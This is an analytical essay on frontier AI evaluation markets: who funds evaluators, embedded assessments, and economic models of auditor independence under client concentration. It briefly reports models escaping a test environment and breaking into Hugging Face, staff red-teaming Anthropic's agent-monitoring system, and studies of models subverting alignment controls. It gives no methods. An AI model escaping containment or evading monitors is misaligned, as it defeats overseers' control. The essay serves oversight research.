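# Client concentration and bilateral dependence in frontier AI audit markets

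## Who buys, who performs and who funds frontier AI evaluations

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, mostly with their own staff, but they bring in outside organisations, called evaluators, for part of the work. This resembles company auditing, in which a company picks and pays the accountant who checks its books, and investors and lenders rely on the accountant's opinion. The market for AI evaluations is much smaller and younger, with only a few buyers and not many sellers, and an evaluator cannot examine an unreleased model until the developer gives it access.

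### Evaluations, audits and embedded evaluations

An evaluation is usually a test in which researchers put a series of questions or scenarios to an AI system and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure ability, for example at hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and some examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking may make it decline such requests from the general public, and one that learns its model lies may disclose this or postpone the release. OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations sorts the claims being tested into what a model can do, how well its safeguards withstand a given attack, and how several models compare under equal conditions.

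*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by someone qualified to judge them, done to assure other people that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. An auditor does that and also evaluates the company against a standard, so an audit produces a conclusion about the company and not only a score. By this definition, most outside work on frontier models is still evaluation rather than auditing. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and that standards for the rest are at an early stage. They propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the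 lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators typically work in the developer's offices and have access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. Earlier outside testers mostly used an external interface, which let them send prompts to a model but showed them little about how the company itself used and monitored it. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit evaluator, ran the first embedded evaluation in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating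 how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face, but the evaluators could not query the model involved.

The term "embedded" has since broadened. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the assessors' access was far narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised two months earlier. The term therefore indicates where evaluators work, but not necessarily how much they can see.

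### Who relies on the results, and why the payer matters

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an association of frontier developers, lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm that a developer ran its own tests properly and drew sound conclusions. They can test the same question with different methods to see whether they get the same answer. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

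Payment raises no special difficulty when a developer buys expertise for its own use, because a company that wants to repair its model has good reason to want the truth about it. Goodfire's work in OpenAI's new programme is an example. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish its findings.

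Brundage and colleagues list the people outside the developer who need to know whether its safeguards work: users, policymakers, investors, insurers, and businesses and government agencies deciding whether to adopt a model. These readers cannot repeat the tests, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expert judgement to interpret. The developer wants a favourable report quickly. If it also chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator's next contract depends on the one party with an interest in good news. This is the basic defect of a client-paid audit, which an organisation buys for itself although others rely on the result. Even without lying, an evaluator can agree to a narrower scope, soften a sentence, or share an awkward finding only in private, and the reader has little chance of noticing.

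Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the standard warning from accounting, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and ignored signs of fraud. They think AI evaluators face the same pressure because many are small, so regular contracts from one developer could make up much of their income. An evaluator's staff may also hold shares in a developer, perhaps from an earlier job there, or hope to work for one later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) the worry an auditor might have after publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

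There is still a reasonable case for letting developers pay, because they have the money, create the risk, and gain when outsiders trust their products. Evaluators also have a reason to protect their reputations, since a report that nobody believes is worth little to the company that bought it. Economists who model auditing try to work out how far reputation can offset the incentive to please a client in order to win the next contract.

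### Four ways to pay for an evaluation

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies currently decide, for the most part, what an evaluation covers, who carries it out, who pays, what the public gets to read and how to interpret the results. Who pays is the easiest of these to see from outside, and four funding arrangements are common.

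Under an arrangement it announced in September 2026, Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate its models. Faculty's staff are to work inside Anthropic, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work is important and urgent and no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. An estimate of Anthropic's value to Accenture as a client would have to include both arrangements, and the evaluation fee may well be the smaller part.

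Developers also pay for tests that other people then use. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI owns those questions and can see the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch holds back. Writing tests and running them are separate jobs, though they can overlap. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford working paper from January 2025, sets out four options for who writes them: government, contractors hired by government, outside organisations funded by grants, or the AI companies themselves.

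Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will take no fee from OpenAI for its embedded work but needs OpenAI's permission at nearly every step. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI covers the cost of computing, approves Transluce's embedded staff, and decides on any request for further access. Even when an evaluator works unpaid, the developer can still give or withhold other things, such as access and computing. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR wrote that working with non-public models, and using AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

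METR is also the clearest example of an evaluator funded by donations. It says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free computing, and it accepted none from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic has been discussing embedded work with METR and other nonprofits that would cover their own costs. Donations can free an evaluator from relying on fees, but they can't secure access to an unreleased model. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, made a similar point in its call for research on capability evaluations, saying that outside evaluators already face significant constraints on access and that tighter security will make access harder to get.

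Taxpayers also fund evaluations, through the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. These public testers don't need developers' business to survive, but they have depended on developers' consent. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the US programme began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntarily in August 2024. These gave the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. In February 2025 the institute authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf, and developers who used that service could choose whether to share the results with the institute.

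These arrangements overlap. Donors fund METR, but it also depends on developers for access, and government testers have needed access too. Measuring evaluators' independence by who pays them therefore misses part of their dependence on developers.

### Counting the evaluations in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), maps a network of developers, evaluators and funders. It draws on 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models to describe their abilities, risks and test results. The paper links every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders.

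Of the 519 evaluations mapped, developers did 68% internally. Others did the remaining 166 or so, an average of slightly more than two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that helps to test its models. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports the evaluators.

With so few funders and evaluators in the field, even randomly allocated grants would leave some funders supporting several evaluators. The researchers therefore compared the concentration they observed with what chance alone would produce, and found it significantly greater. Small numbers alone are unlikely to explain the clustering, but the comparison does not identify its cause. A handful of foundations might have taken an interest in the subject before others did, or funders might follow one another to evaluators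 who already have access to a developer's models. These explanations would call for quite different remedies.

The 68% counts evaluations without weighting them, so a short test and a campaign of several weeks could each add one to the total. Developers write the system cards, so any outside evaluation they chose not to cite would be missing. The map contains only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose, as the researchers stress. Undisclosed payments from developers would make the evaluators look more independent than they are. The effect on the concentration result is less clear, because undisclosed money could come from the same few sources or from new ones.

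Even full and honest disclosure of funding would not reveal some ties between evaluators and AI companies. METR has voluntarily disclosed that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with such staff. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which asks them to report their working conditions and conflicts of interest. However, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group behind the standard, told NPR that transparency overall is "quite poor".

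The ICML study is best treated as preliminary. I would not rely on the exact percentage, but the general picture of a small group of outside evaluators that appear repeatedly fits what evaluators and developers themselves say about the field.

 The number of people who can do this work points the same way.

### How large the supply is

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed private verifiers, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most are small. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in March 2024, and CNBC counted fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Its funding has grown faster. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. This comparison somewhat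 overstates the growth, because commitments are promises that donors may pay out over several years. Even so, money seems to constrain METR less than before, and trained people may now be the scarcer resource.

The embedded teams are small too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR is due to run two separate assessments at OpenAI in the same programme. It sent two employees and a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation.

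Several kinds of new supplier are entering the market. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Accenture has a large consulting business with staff to spare, which none of the nonprofits has, but it also has the other commercial ties that come with such a business.

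Even a new organisation will find it difficult to recruit people with no such ties. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the developers' staff during their career. New evaluators therefore increase capacity sooner than they make evaluation more independent of the industry.

These sums are tiny compared with the developers' resources. According to CNBC, the leading labs have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. METR's $71 million, probably the most striking sum on the evaluators' side, is less than 1% of even $10 billion. Demand for outside evaluation is also rising. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or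 evaluator. Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now."

Four features of this market affect whether an evaluator can risk reporting bad news. There are few clients, so an evaluator that loses one frontier developer has only a handful of others to turn to. Evaluators have no access to unreleased models, internal records or staff without the developer's permission. There are also few auditors, so a developer has a limited choice of credible replacements. Finally, a reader who relies on a misleading evaluation currently has little prospect of holding the evaluator liable.

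## Economic models of an auditor with a few large clients

An auditor that could immediately replace a lost client on the same terms would have no financial reason to please any client. Economists who study auditor independence therefore start with what makes a client hard to replace. In two papers published in 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo traced this difficulty to the cost of starting work with a new client. She also argued that an auditor with many clients is less tempted to please any one of them.

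### How auditor and client come to depend on each other

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing*, set out DeAngelo's reasoning. She assumes that the first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Auditors competing for a new client know that the winner will have a cost advantage in later years, so they cut their first-year bids by as much as that advantage is worth. The first year's fee therefore falls below the cost of the work, which accountants call low-balling, and the winner recovers the difference from later fees.

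Suppose an audit engagement lasts two years, and the first audit costs any auditor $100,000 while the second costs the incumbent only $70,000. A rival would still need $100,000 in the second year, so the incumbent can charge almost that much and make a profit of about $30,000. Bidders foresee this profit, so competition pushes the first year's fee down to about $70,000. The winner therefore loses about $30,000 in the first year and recovers it only if the client stays. The second-year profit is the quasi-rent, the amount an auditor earns from keeping a client beyond what it could earn by replacing it. The auditor's incentive to bias its report comes from this future income, not from the first year's loss, which it can't undo.

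The client would also lose by switching, because it would have to find a new auditor and explain its business again. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) describes the result, in DeAngelo's terms, as a bilateral monopoly, in which each side is worth more to the other than any replacement would be. The two losses need not be equal. If a switch would cost the client $5,000 and the auditor $30,000, the client has much more bargaining power in a dispute over the wording of a report.

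The size of these quasi-rents in practice is less certain. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997), in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, later cited an estimate that the risk of an auditor and client parting rises for the first four years and then falls. They take this pattern as a sign that both have invested in the relationship. But the same pattern would appear if badly matched pairs separated early, so it is weak evidence for DeAngelo's mechanism.

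For AI evaluators, start-up costs include winning the developer's approval for an embedded team and learning the developer's internal tools. Some of that knowledge is of little use at another company. I know of no measurement of these costs.

### Other clients as a bond

DeAngelo argues that the risk of losing other clients counters an auditor's incentive to misreport for any one client. Clients pay for a report that outsiders will believe, and an auditor caught misreporting can't supply one. The quasi-rents from all the other clients therefore act as what she calls a "collateral bond", which the auditor forfeits if it misreports and readers find out.

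A simple version of the honest-reporting condition shows why the number of clients matters. Let *q* be the quasi-rent from the client that wants a favourable report, and *Q* the total from all clients. Let *s* be the chance that this client leaves after an honest but unfavourable report, and *d* the chance that a false report comes to light and drives the other clients away. Honesty then has an expected cost of *s* × *q*, and a false report has an expected cost of *d* × (*Q* − *q*). Honesty costs no more than cheating when

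*s* × *q* ≤ *d* × (*Q* − *q*).

If an auditor has *n* clients of equal value and the displeased one is certain to leave, the auditor has enough reason to be honest when the chance of exposure, *d*, is at least 1/(*n* − 1). That threshold is 1% with 101 clients, 25% with five, and 100% with two. An auditor with a single client has no other clients to lose, so the risk of exposure gives it no reason to be honest.

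Doubling every fee doubles both sides of the inequality, so the result depends on the share of fees that comes from one client, not on the size of the fees. An audit firm's size is therefore a poor proxy for its independence when one client dominates. DeAngelo treated size as a good proxy because large firms have more clients.

A client's importance also depends on whether one compares it with the whole firm or the local office. Reynolds and Francis calculated that the largest client of each of the five biggest American accounting firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the combined sales of that firm's clients. In the local offices that sign the reports, the average client accounted for around 8%, and some offices had only one listed client. Losing a large client can lead to redundancies in that office and lower pay for its partners. Those partners therefore face most of the temptation, while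 much of the bond belongs to partners elsewhere. Later studies of company audits have tested whether this changes what offices report. The same problem could arise in Accenture's work for Anthropic, because a client that provides a tiny share of a global consulting firm's revenue may be very important to the team evaluating its models.

Arthur Andersen had a very large bond of this kind. Antle and colleagues wrote in 1997 that any threat to an accounting firm's independence put all its audit revenue at risk, and that the six largest firms, including Andersen, together earned over $6 billion a year from audits. Andersen's other clients did leave after the Enron scandal broke, much as DeAngelo's argument implies, but the prospect of losing them had not been enough to make the firm stand up to Enron.

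Simunic and Stein also consider it extreme to assume that an auditor caught cheating must lose all its other clients. In their analysis, it can move down the market and serve clients who need less credibility, so the bond is smaller than DeAngelo supposed. They add that an auditor who hides a known material error commits fraud, and that the threat of prison or losing a licence probably outweighs any concern about fees. On this view, deliberate lying should be equally rare at large and small firms, and auditors differ mainly in how well they judge ambiguous cases.

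That second objection is much less reassuring for AI evaluations. An evaluator has no professional licence to lose and currently faces little risk of liability, and because there are few agreed standards, much of its work involves ambiguous cases. For example, it must often use judgement to decide whether a model's odd behaviour in a test deserves a warning in the summary or a line in an appendix, and it can be lenient without saying anything false.

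### A second reputation, for leniency

DeAngelo's bond depends on the other clients wanting a strict auditor. Credit rating agencies show what can happen when clients want leniency instead. The issuer of a security pays an agency to rate how likely the issuer is to repay, and investors rely on the rating. Frenkel (2015) argues in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* that an agency has reason to build two reputations, a public one for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among issuers. In markets with few issuers, the two incentives together may lead the agency to inflate its ratings.

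A rating agency can be known as strict among investors and lenient among issuers, because the two groups learn different things from the same rating. Suppose a bank sells a bundle of mortgages it knows are weak. If the agency gives the bundle a top rating, the bank learns immediately that the agency is lenient. Investors find out only if borrowers stop paying, perhaps years later, and even then they can't easily tell a dishonest rating from bad luck. Meanwhile, the bank returns with its next bundle and another fee. A strict rating would have protected the investors, who don't pay the agency, and given the bank a reason to try another agency.

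A rating agency has more reason to inflate ratings when it has few issuers, because they are more likely to return the favour. When thousands of companies each issue a bond once in several years, any one of them brings the agency little future business, and the others may never learn how the agency treated it. A handful of banks that bring new securities to market every month will remember, and each controls a large part of the agency's future income. Frenkel offers this as an explanation of why inflated ratings appeared specifically in securities built from mortgages and other debts before the financial crisis. But those products were also new and hard to value, so the theory alone cannot show how much of the inflation came from having few issuers.

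Frenkel's argument reverses the role of the other clients. Suppose an honest, unfavourable report also carries a chance *r* of driving them away, because they now expect the same treatment. The condition for honesty becomes

*s* × *q* ≤ (*d* − *r*) × (*Q* − *q*).

This inequality is only a shorthand for comparing the two arguments, but it shows when they reach different conclusions. If being exposed for cheating is a greater danger to the auditor's business than a reputation for strictness (*d* larger than *r*), having more clients still gives the auditor more reason to be honest. Once a reputation for strictness is the greater danger, the right-hand side is negative and honesty is never the more profitable choice, however many clients the auditor has, because strictness puts more of their business at risk than cheating does.

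A rating agency with a reputation for leniency must still be accurate enough for investors to use its ratings, because issuers will not pay for ratings that investors ignore. For AI evaluations, this suggests watching the cases that matter most to a developer, such as a finding that could delay a major release. An evaluator could have a good record on routine tests and still be lenient in those cases.

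### What each side can withhold

In 1974, before DeAngelo wrote, Arieh Goldman and Benzion Barlev studied the balance of power between auditor and client by comparing auditors with professionals such as doctors. A patient both needs the doctor's skill and benefits from it. Company managers hire and pay the auditor, but investors get most of the benefit of an honest audit, and because audits follow a fairly standard routine, another firm can do the work. This gives managers power over the auditor, because they can withhold work and fees it badly wants and get much the same service elsewhere.

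Two years later Donald Nichols and Kenneth Price analysed the same conflict with exchange theory, a branch of sociology in which one party's power over another equals the second party's dependence on the first. A party is more dependent the more it wants what the other controls, and less dependent when it has alternatives. The analysis gives little weight to reputation and focuses on which party could leave and what it would lose by leaving.

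If a frontier developer withholds its fees, donors or governments might replace them. Nothing can replace access to the developer's model, because testing a competitor's model is no substitute. An evaluator can withhold its staff's skills and the use of its name. The skills may be hard to replace, because probing a new model is much less routine than checking a set of accounts. METR, for example, found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring system that Anthropic's own staff had not found.

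Until laws such as the one in Illinois take effect, frontier developers can usually release a model without an outside evaluator's opinion, whereas most listed companies that dismiss their auditor have to appoint another. Counting rival evaluators therefore understates how easily a developer can do without any one of them.

These theories differ on the effect of consulting work. Goldman and Barlev thought it could strengthen an auditor, because managers value the help and would not want to lose it. In DeAngelo's framework, the same work adds to the quasi-rent that the auditor would lose. Both effects can be present, and the outcome depends on whether the client's or the auditor's dependence grows more. Antle and colleagues saw no evidence of harm, noting that at most three of 610 claims against the largest accounting firms alleged that other services had compromised the auditor. That is only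 modest reassurance, since an auditor's quiet concession rarely leads to a lawsuit. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, whose members sold such services, had also commissioned their report.

Some evidence suggests that auditors become more lenient when they have fewer other clients to turn to. In *Contagious Deregulation*, Kalmenovitz studied US federal grants after deregulation had reduced the demand for grant auditors, and found that auditors became more lenient with their remaining clients, even though the rules for those clients had not changed. The deregulation nearly doubled the estimated costs that discourage an auditor from giving a negative opinion. The size of that increase depends on the structure of the model, but its direction is what the power analyses would predict. An auditor's independence from a client can therefore weaken because other clients have left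 the market, even if its relationship with that client has not changed.

### A market with about five buyers

Australian auditing guidance, which Reynolds and Francis cite, suggested that an audit office should get no more than roughly 15% of its fees from one client. An auditor needs at least seven equal clients to stay below that limit. There are about five frontier developers, so an evaluator that worked equally for all of them would earn about 20% of its income from each and could comply only by finding other sources of income. Few evaluators are likely to spread their work so evenly.

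The clients are also unlikely to act independently. DeAngelo's bond is strongest when the other clients have no sympathy for the one that wants a favour. Frontier developers compete fiercely, but they face similar criticism and staff move between them. A developer might be pleased to see an evaluator embarrass a rival but still hesitate to give that evaluator access. This raises *r*. I expect this to be the most serious problem with applying the bonding argument here, although there are no public data on how one developer reacts to an evaluator's unfavourable report on another.

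Flaws in an AI evaluation may also be unlikely to come to light. When an audited company fails, investors can go back to the accounts and ask what the auditor missed. An AI evaluation may never be tested this way, because the dangerous behaviour might not occur in public, or might occur only after the developer has changed the model. Large clients do offer some protection, since more people will scrutinise the reports on them. Reynolds and Francis argue that a prominent client therefore gives an auditor a reason to be stricter. They observe that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting firms. Frontier developers attract at least as much attention, but without liability the evaluator risks only its reputation.

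Contracts in this market are few, large and irregular. An evaluator with a six-person engagement either keeps the work or has to find something else for six people to do, so each renewal decision matters more than an annual average would suggest. A contract that both sides know to be the last creates little temptation to please the client, because there is no future income to protect. Short pilots are harder to interpret, because an evaluator that expects a longer agreement to follow most wants to make a good impression during the pilot.

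DeAngelo's model assumes an auditor that maximises income, but several of the leading evaluators are nonprofits, which is a reason to expect better behaviour from them. Their staff presumably care whether their findings are true, and their donors would have reason to leave an evaluator that became known for leniency, so those donors can serve as part of the bond. The model still applies to nonprofits, with access in place of profit, because *q* need not be money. A nonprofit that exists to study dangerous AI models loses something valuable when a developer shuts it out, and the more good it believes its access does, the more easily it can justify a small concession to keep it. However, an evaluator that values honesty for its own sake will accept a larger loss before giving way.

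### When developers need a credible evaluator

The argument so far may seem to underestimate developers' own interest in honest evaluation. Antle and colleagues write that honest clients want independent auditors, and Simunic and Stein explain why even selfish managers want them. A bank that doubts a company's accounts charges a higher interest rate or refuses the loan, and a suspicious investor offers less for the shares. Managers bear these costs, so they benefit from hiring an auditor whom outsiders trust. Antle and colleagues cite a figure from the large accounting firms that 94% of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange published audited accounts before American securities law required independent audits. This is good evidence that companies will buy audits voluntarily, but it doesn't show that they chose strict auditors.

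In Simunic and Stein's analysis, readers want more credibility when an error would harm them more and when they already suspect one. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. A hospital or bank choosing a model can refuse to buy one that nobody has tested properly, and an insurer can charge a higher premium. But this pressure comes only from people who do business with the developer. Someone whose water supply fails because a criminal used an AI model to attack it may never have bought anything from the model's developer, and had no earlier chance to charge it for the risk. A developer's commercial need for credibility will therefore tend to be smaller than the public's need for it.

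The developer's interest also changes once it knows the result. Before the tests, it wants an evaluator whose good opinion will carry weight, but after a bad result, it would like that same evaluator to soften one report. These wishes are compatible because a lenient report is worth most when it comes from an evaluator known to be strict. The need for credibility can therefore be raised as an objection to Frenkel's argument, but the argument also depends on it.

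Bilateral dependence gives the evaluator power in some circumstances. Readers have to care who signed the report, because if any outside evaluator is acceptable, the developer can choose a more agreeable one. The evaluator has more power if the developer needs the report by a fixed date, or if a law forbids release without one. The evaluator must also be able to leave and say publicly why. A developer that has announced a well-known evaluator would find such a departure awkward to explain, whereas one that can end the work quietly under a confidentiality agreement has little to fear. Income from other sources can make the evaluator's threat to leave more believable, although the evaluator would still lose its access by leaving.

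An evaluator with this much power could misuse it. *The Auditor and the Firm: A Simple Model of Corporate Cheating and Intermediation* models an auditor that may collude with a client or extort money from it, and the results differ depending on whether the firm or a group of investors hires the auditor. An indispensable AI evaluator could likewise demand an excessive fee for a clean report. But as long as developers can still refuse access or go without an outside evaluation, collusion is the more pressing risk.

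## How few clients, access, scarcity and missing liability combine: a worked example

The simple version of DeAngelo's argument assumes that an exposed auditor loses all its other clients, and it leaves out access and legal damages. A longer inequality can include both, along with Frenkel's point that other clients may prefer a lenient auditor. The example below uses assumed numbers. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI evaluators, so the percentages are not estimates of how evaluators behave. The example shows how much each condition worsens the others, which is hard to judge without numbers.

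### The honest-reporting condition in full

Suppose an auditor has *N* equally valuable clients and finds something seriously wrong at one of them. It can write a true, unfavourable report or a false, favourable one. Honest reporting pays when

*p* × [*L* + *f* × (*N* − 1) × *S*] ≥ *q* × (*S* + *A*) + *r* × (*N* − 1) × *S*.

The left side is the expected cost of the false report, and the right side is the expected cost of the true one. Here *p* and *q* replace *d* and *s* from the shorter version, in which *q* meant the quasi-rent.

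- *S* is the quasi-rent from one client over the whole expected relationship. Setting it at 1 makes it the unit for every other amount.
- *A* is the value of the access that the auditor loses along with the displeased client.
- *L* is what the auditor itself would pay in damages or fines for an exposed false report.
- *p* is the chance that a false favourable report comes to light.
- *f* is the share of the other clients that leave after exposure.
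- *q* is the chance that a true unfavourable report loses the client.
- *r* is the chance that each other client also withdraws after a true unfavourable report, because it expects the same treatment.

The example starts with an auditor that has 50 clients, no valuable access and no liability, with *q* and *f* both set at 0.5. A true report has a 50% chance of losing the auditor one client, an expected loss of 0.5 clients. If a false report were exposed, the auditor would lose half of its other 49 clients, or 24.5. Honesty is therefore in the auditor's interest if the chance of exposure is at least 0.5 ÷ 24.5, or about 2%. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps each change in later rows.

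| Change | Expected cost of a true report | Cost if a false report is exposed | Exposure chance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 clients | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 49 = 24.5 | 2% |
| Five clients | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 25% |
| Add access, *A* = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 2 | 75% |
| Add withdrawal by other clients, *r* = 0.2 | 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.3 | 2 | 115% (impossible) |
| Add liability, *L* = 10 | 2.3 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 19% |

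In the row with a figure of 115%, an auditor loses more, on average, by telling the truth than by lying, even if exposure is certain. With damages worth ten clients, lying loses the auditor more, but only if the auditor expects at least roughly a one in five chance of exposure.

Dependence on access triples the necessary chance of exposure, regardless of the number of clients. With 50 clients, it would rise only from 2% to 6%, and a moderately attentive public might make exposure that likely. With five clients, it rises from 25% to 75%. Dependence on access is therefore a much greater problem for an evaluator that also has few clients.

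### How far the results depend on the numbers

The 115% is sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the figure would be 95%, and honesty would at least be possible. Some evidence from company audits suggests that clients watch one another. University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* describes research showing that companies tend to leave an audit office after another company in their industry has left it. They may be worried about the quality of the office's work, not its strictness. Even so, if an honest report drives away one client, others who had no objection to honesty could follow.

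The inequality counts access as a loss when the displeased client leaves, but not when other clients leave after exposure. This is reasonable if one developer's model matters much more to the evaluator than any other, as it might for a team that exists to study that model. Suppose instead that every client provides access worth 2 and withdraws it on leaving. Each client is then worth 3, and the 75% in the table falls back to 25%. Adding *r* = 0.2 gives 65% instead of 115%. Control of access therefore damages honesty most when an evaluator depends on one developer for access.

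Other simplifications matter less or have more obvious effects. The inequality assumes that the client who received the false report stays after exposure. If that client were as likely to leave as the others, the 25% for five clients would become 20%. The inequality also assumes the auditor cares only about average gains and losses, but a cautious auditor might give extra weight to a small chance of ruin. If the auditor also valued honesty for its own sake as much as it values one client, the 115% would fall to 65%.

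The most misleading simplification is probably that auditors can only choose between a true report and a false one, when they can also soften a report without lying. Softening is harder to detect and to punish, so both *p* and *L* are smaller.

Some results do not depend on the chosen numbers. Raising *q*, *A* or *r* always makes honesty harder to sustain, and raising *L* or *f* always makes it easier, as long as the auditor has more than one client. With no access value, no liability and no withdrawal by other clients, the chance of exposure needed to sustain honesty is *q* ÷ *f* divided by the number of other clients. Without liability, the auditor is never better off being honest if *r* is at least as large as *f*, however likely exposure is.

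Adding clients does not always help. As the number of clients grows, the exposure chance needed approaches *r* ÷ *f*, which is 40% with the values in the table. An auditor without liability can't get below that level by adding clients. With liability of 10, going from five clients to 50 would raise the exposure chance needed from 19% to 33%, because the damages stay the same while a reputation for strictness puts more business at risk. This assumes that *r* stays at 0.2, although Frenkel's argument implies that it should fall with more clients.

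### Scarce auditors before a report

The number of auditors affects the inequality only through *q*, *r* and *f*, and how it affects them depends on whether the client has to obtain a report.

If audits are voluntary, an evaluator gains little power from being hard to replace, because the developer can release its model without an audit. There is therefore no good reason to lower *q* or *r*, and the figure remains 115%.

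A legal audit requirement changes this when qualified auditors are scarce, because a developer will be more reluctant to dismiss one. Suppose *q* falls to 0.1 and *r* to zero, with access still worth 2 and no liability. The true report now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and exposure still costs 2, so an exposure chance of 15% is enough. Removing the threat from other clients lowers the required chance from 115% to 75%, and the smaller chance of losing the displeased client lowers it to 15%. Both the requirement and the scarcity are necessary. If a developer could choose among twenty approved auditors, it could easily replace a strict one, and *q* would rise again.

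American public companies are legally required to be audited, but suitable auditors are scarce. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed this market after the collapse of Arthur Andersen had reduced the number of very large accounting firms from five to four. According to GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), those four firms audited 98% of public companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Among the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue, 82% thought they could choose from three firms at most, and 86% were unlikely to consider one of the next four largest. Independence rules sometimes narrowed the choice further, because they bar a firm from auditing a company to which it sells certain other services, and 96% of the large companies bought some non-audit service from one of the biggest firms.

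GAO counted only 102 auditor changes among the Fortune 1000 between January 2003 and June 2007, or a little over 2% of the companies a year. This fits a low *q*, and 44% of the large companies that had stayed with their auditor said the time, effort and cost of switching had weighed heavily in that decision. But a company also has no reason to dismiss an auditor that never displeases it, and we can't tell from the low rate of change which explanation is more important.

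### Scarce auditors after exposure

Scarcity also protects an auditor that has misreported. Its clients may have no other auditor to switch to, and the authorities may be unwilling to put it out of business. Both reduce *f*, the share of other clients that leave, and so weaken the punishment that DeAngelo's argument depends on.

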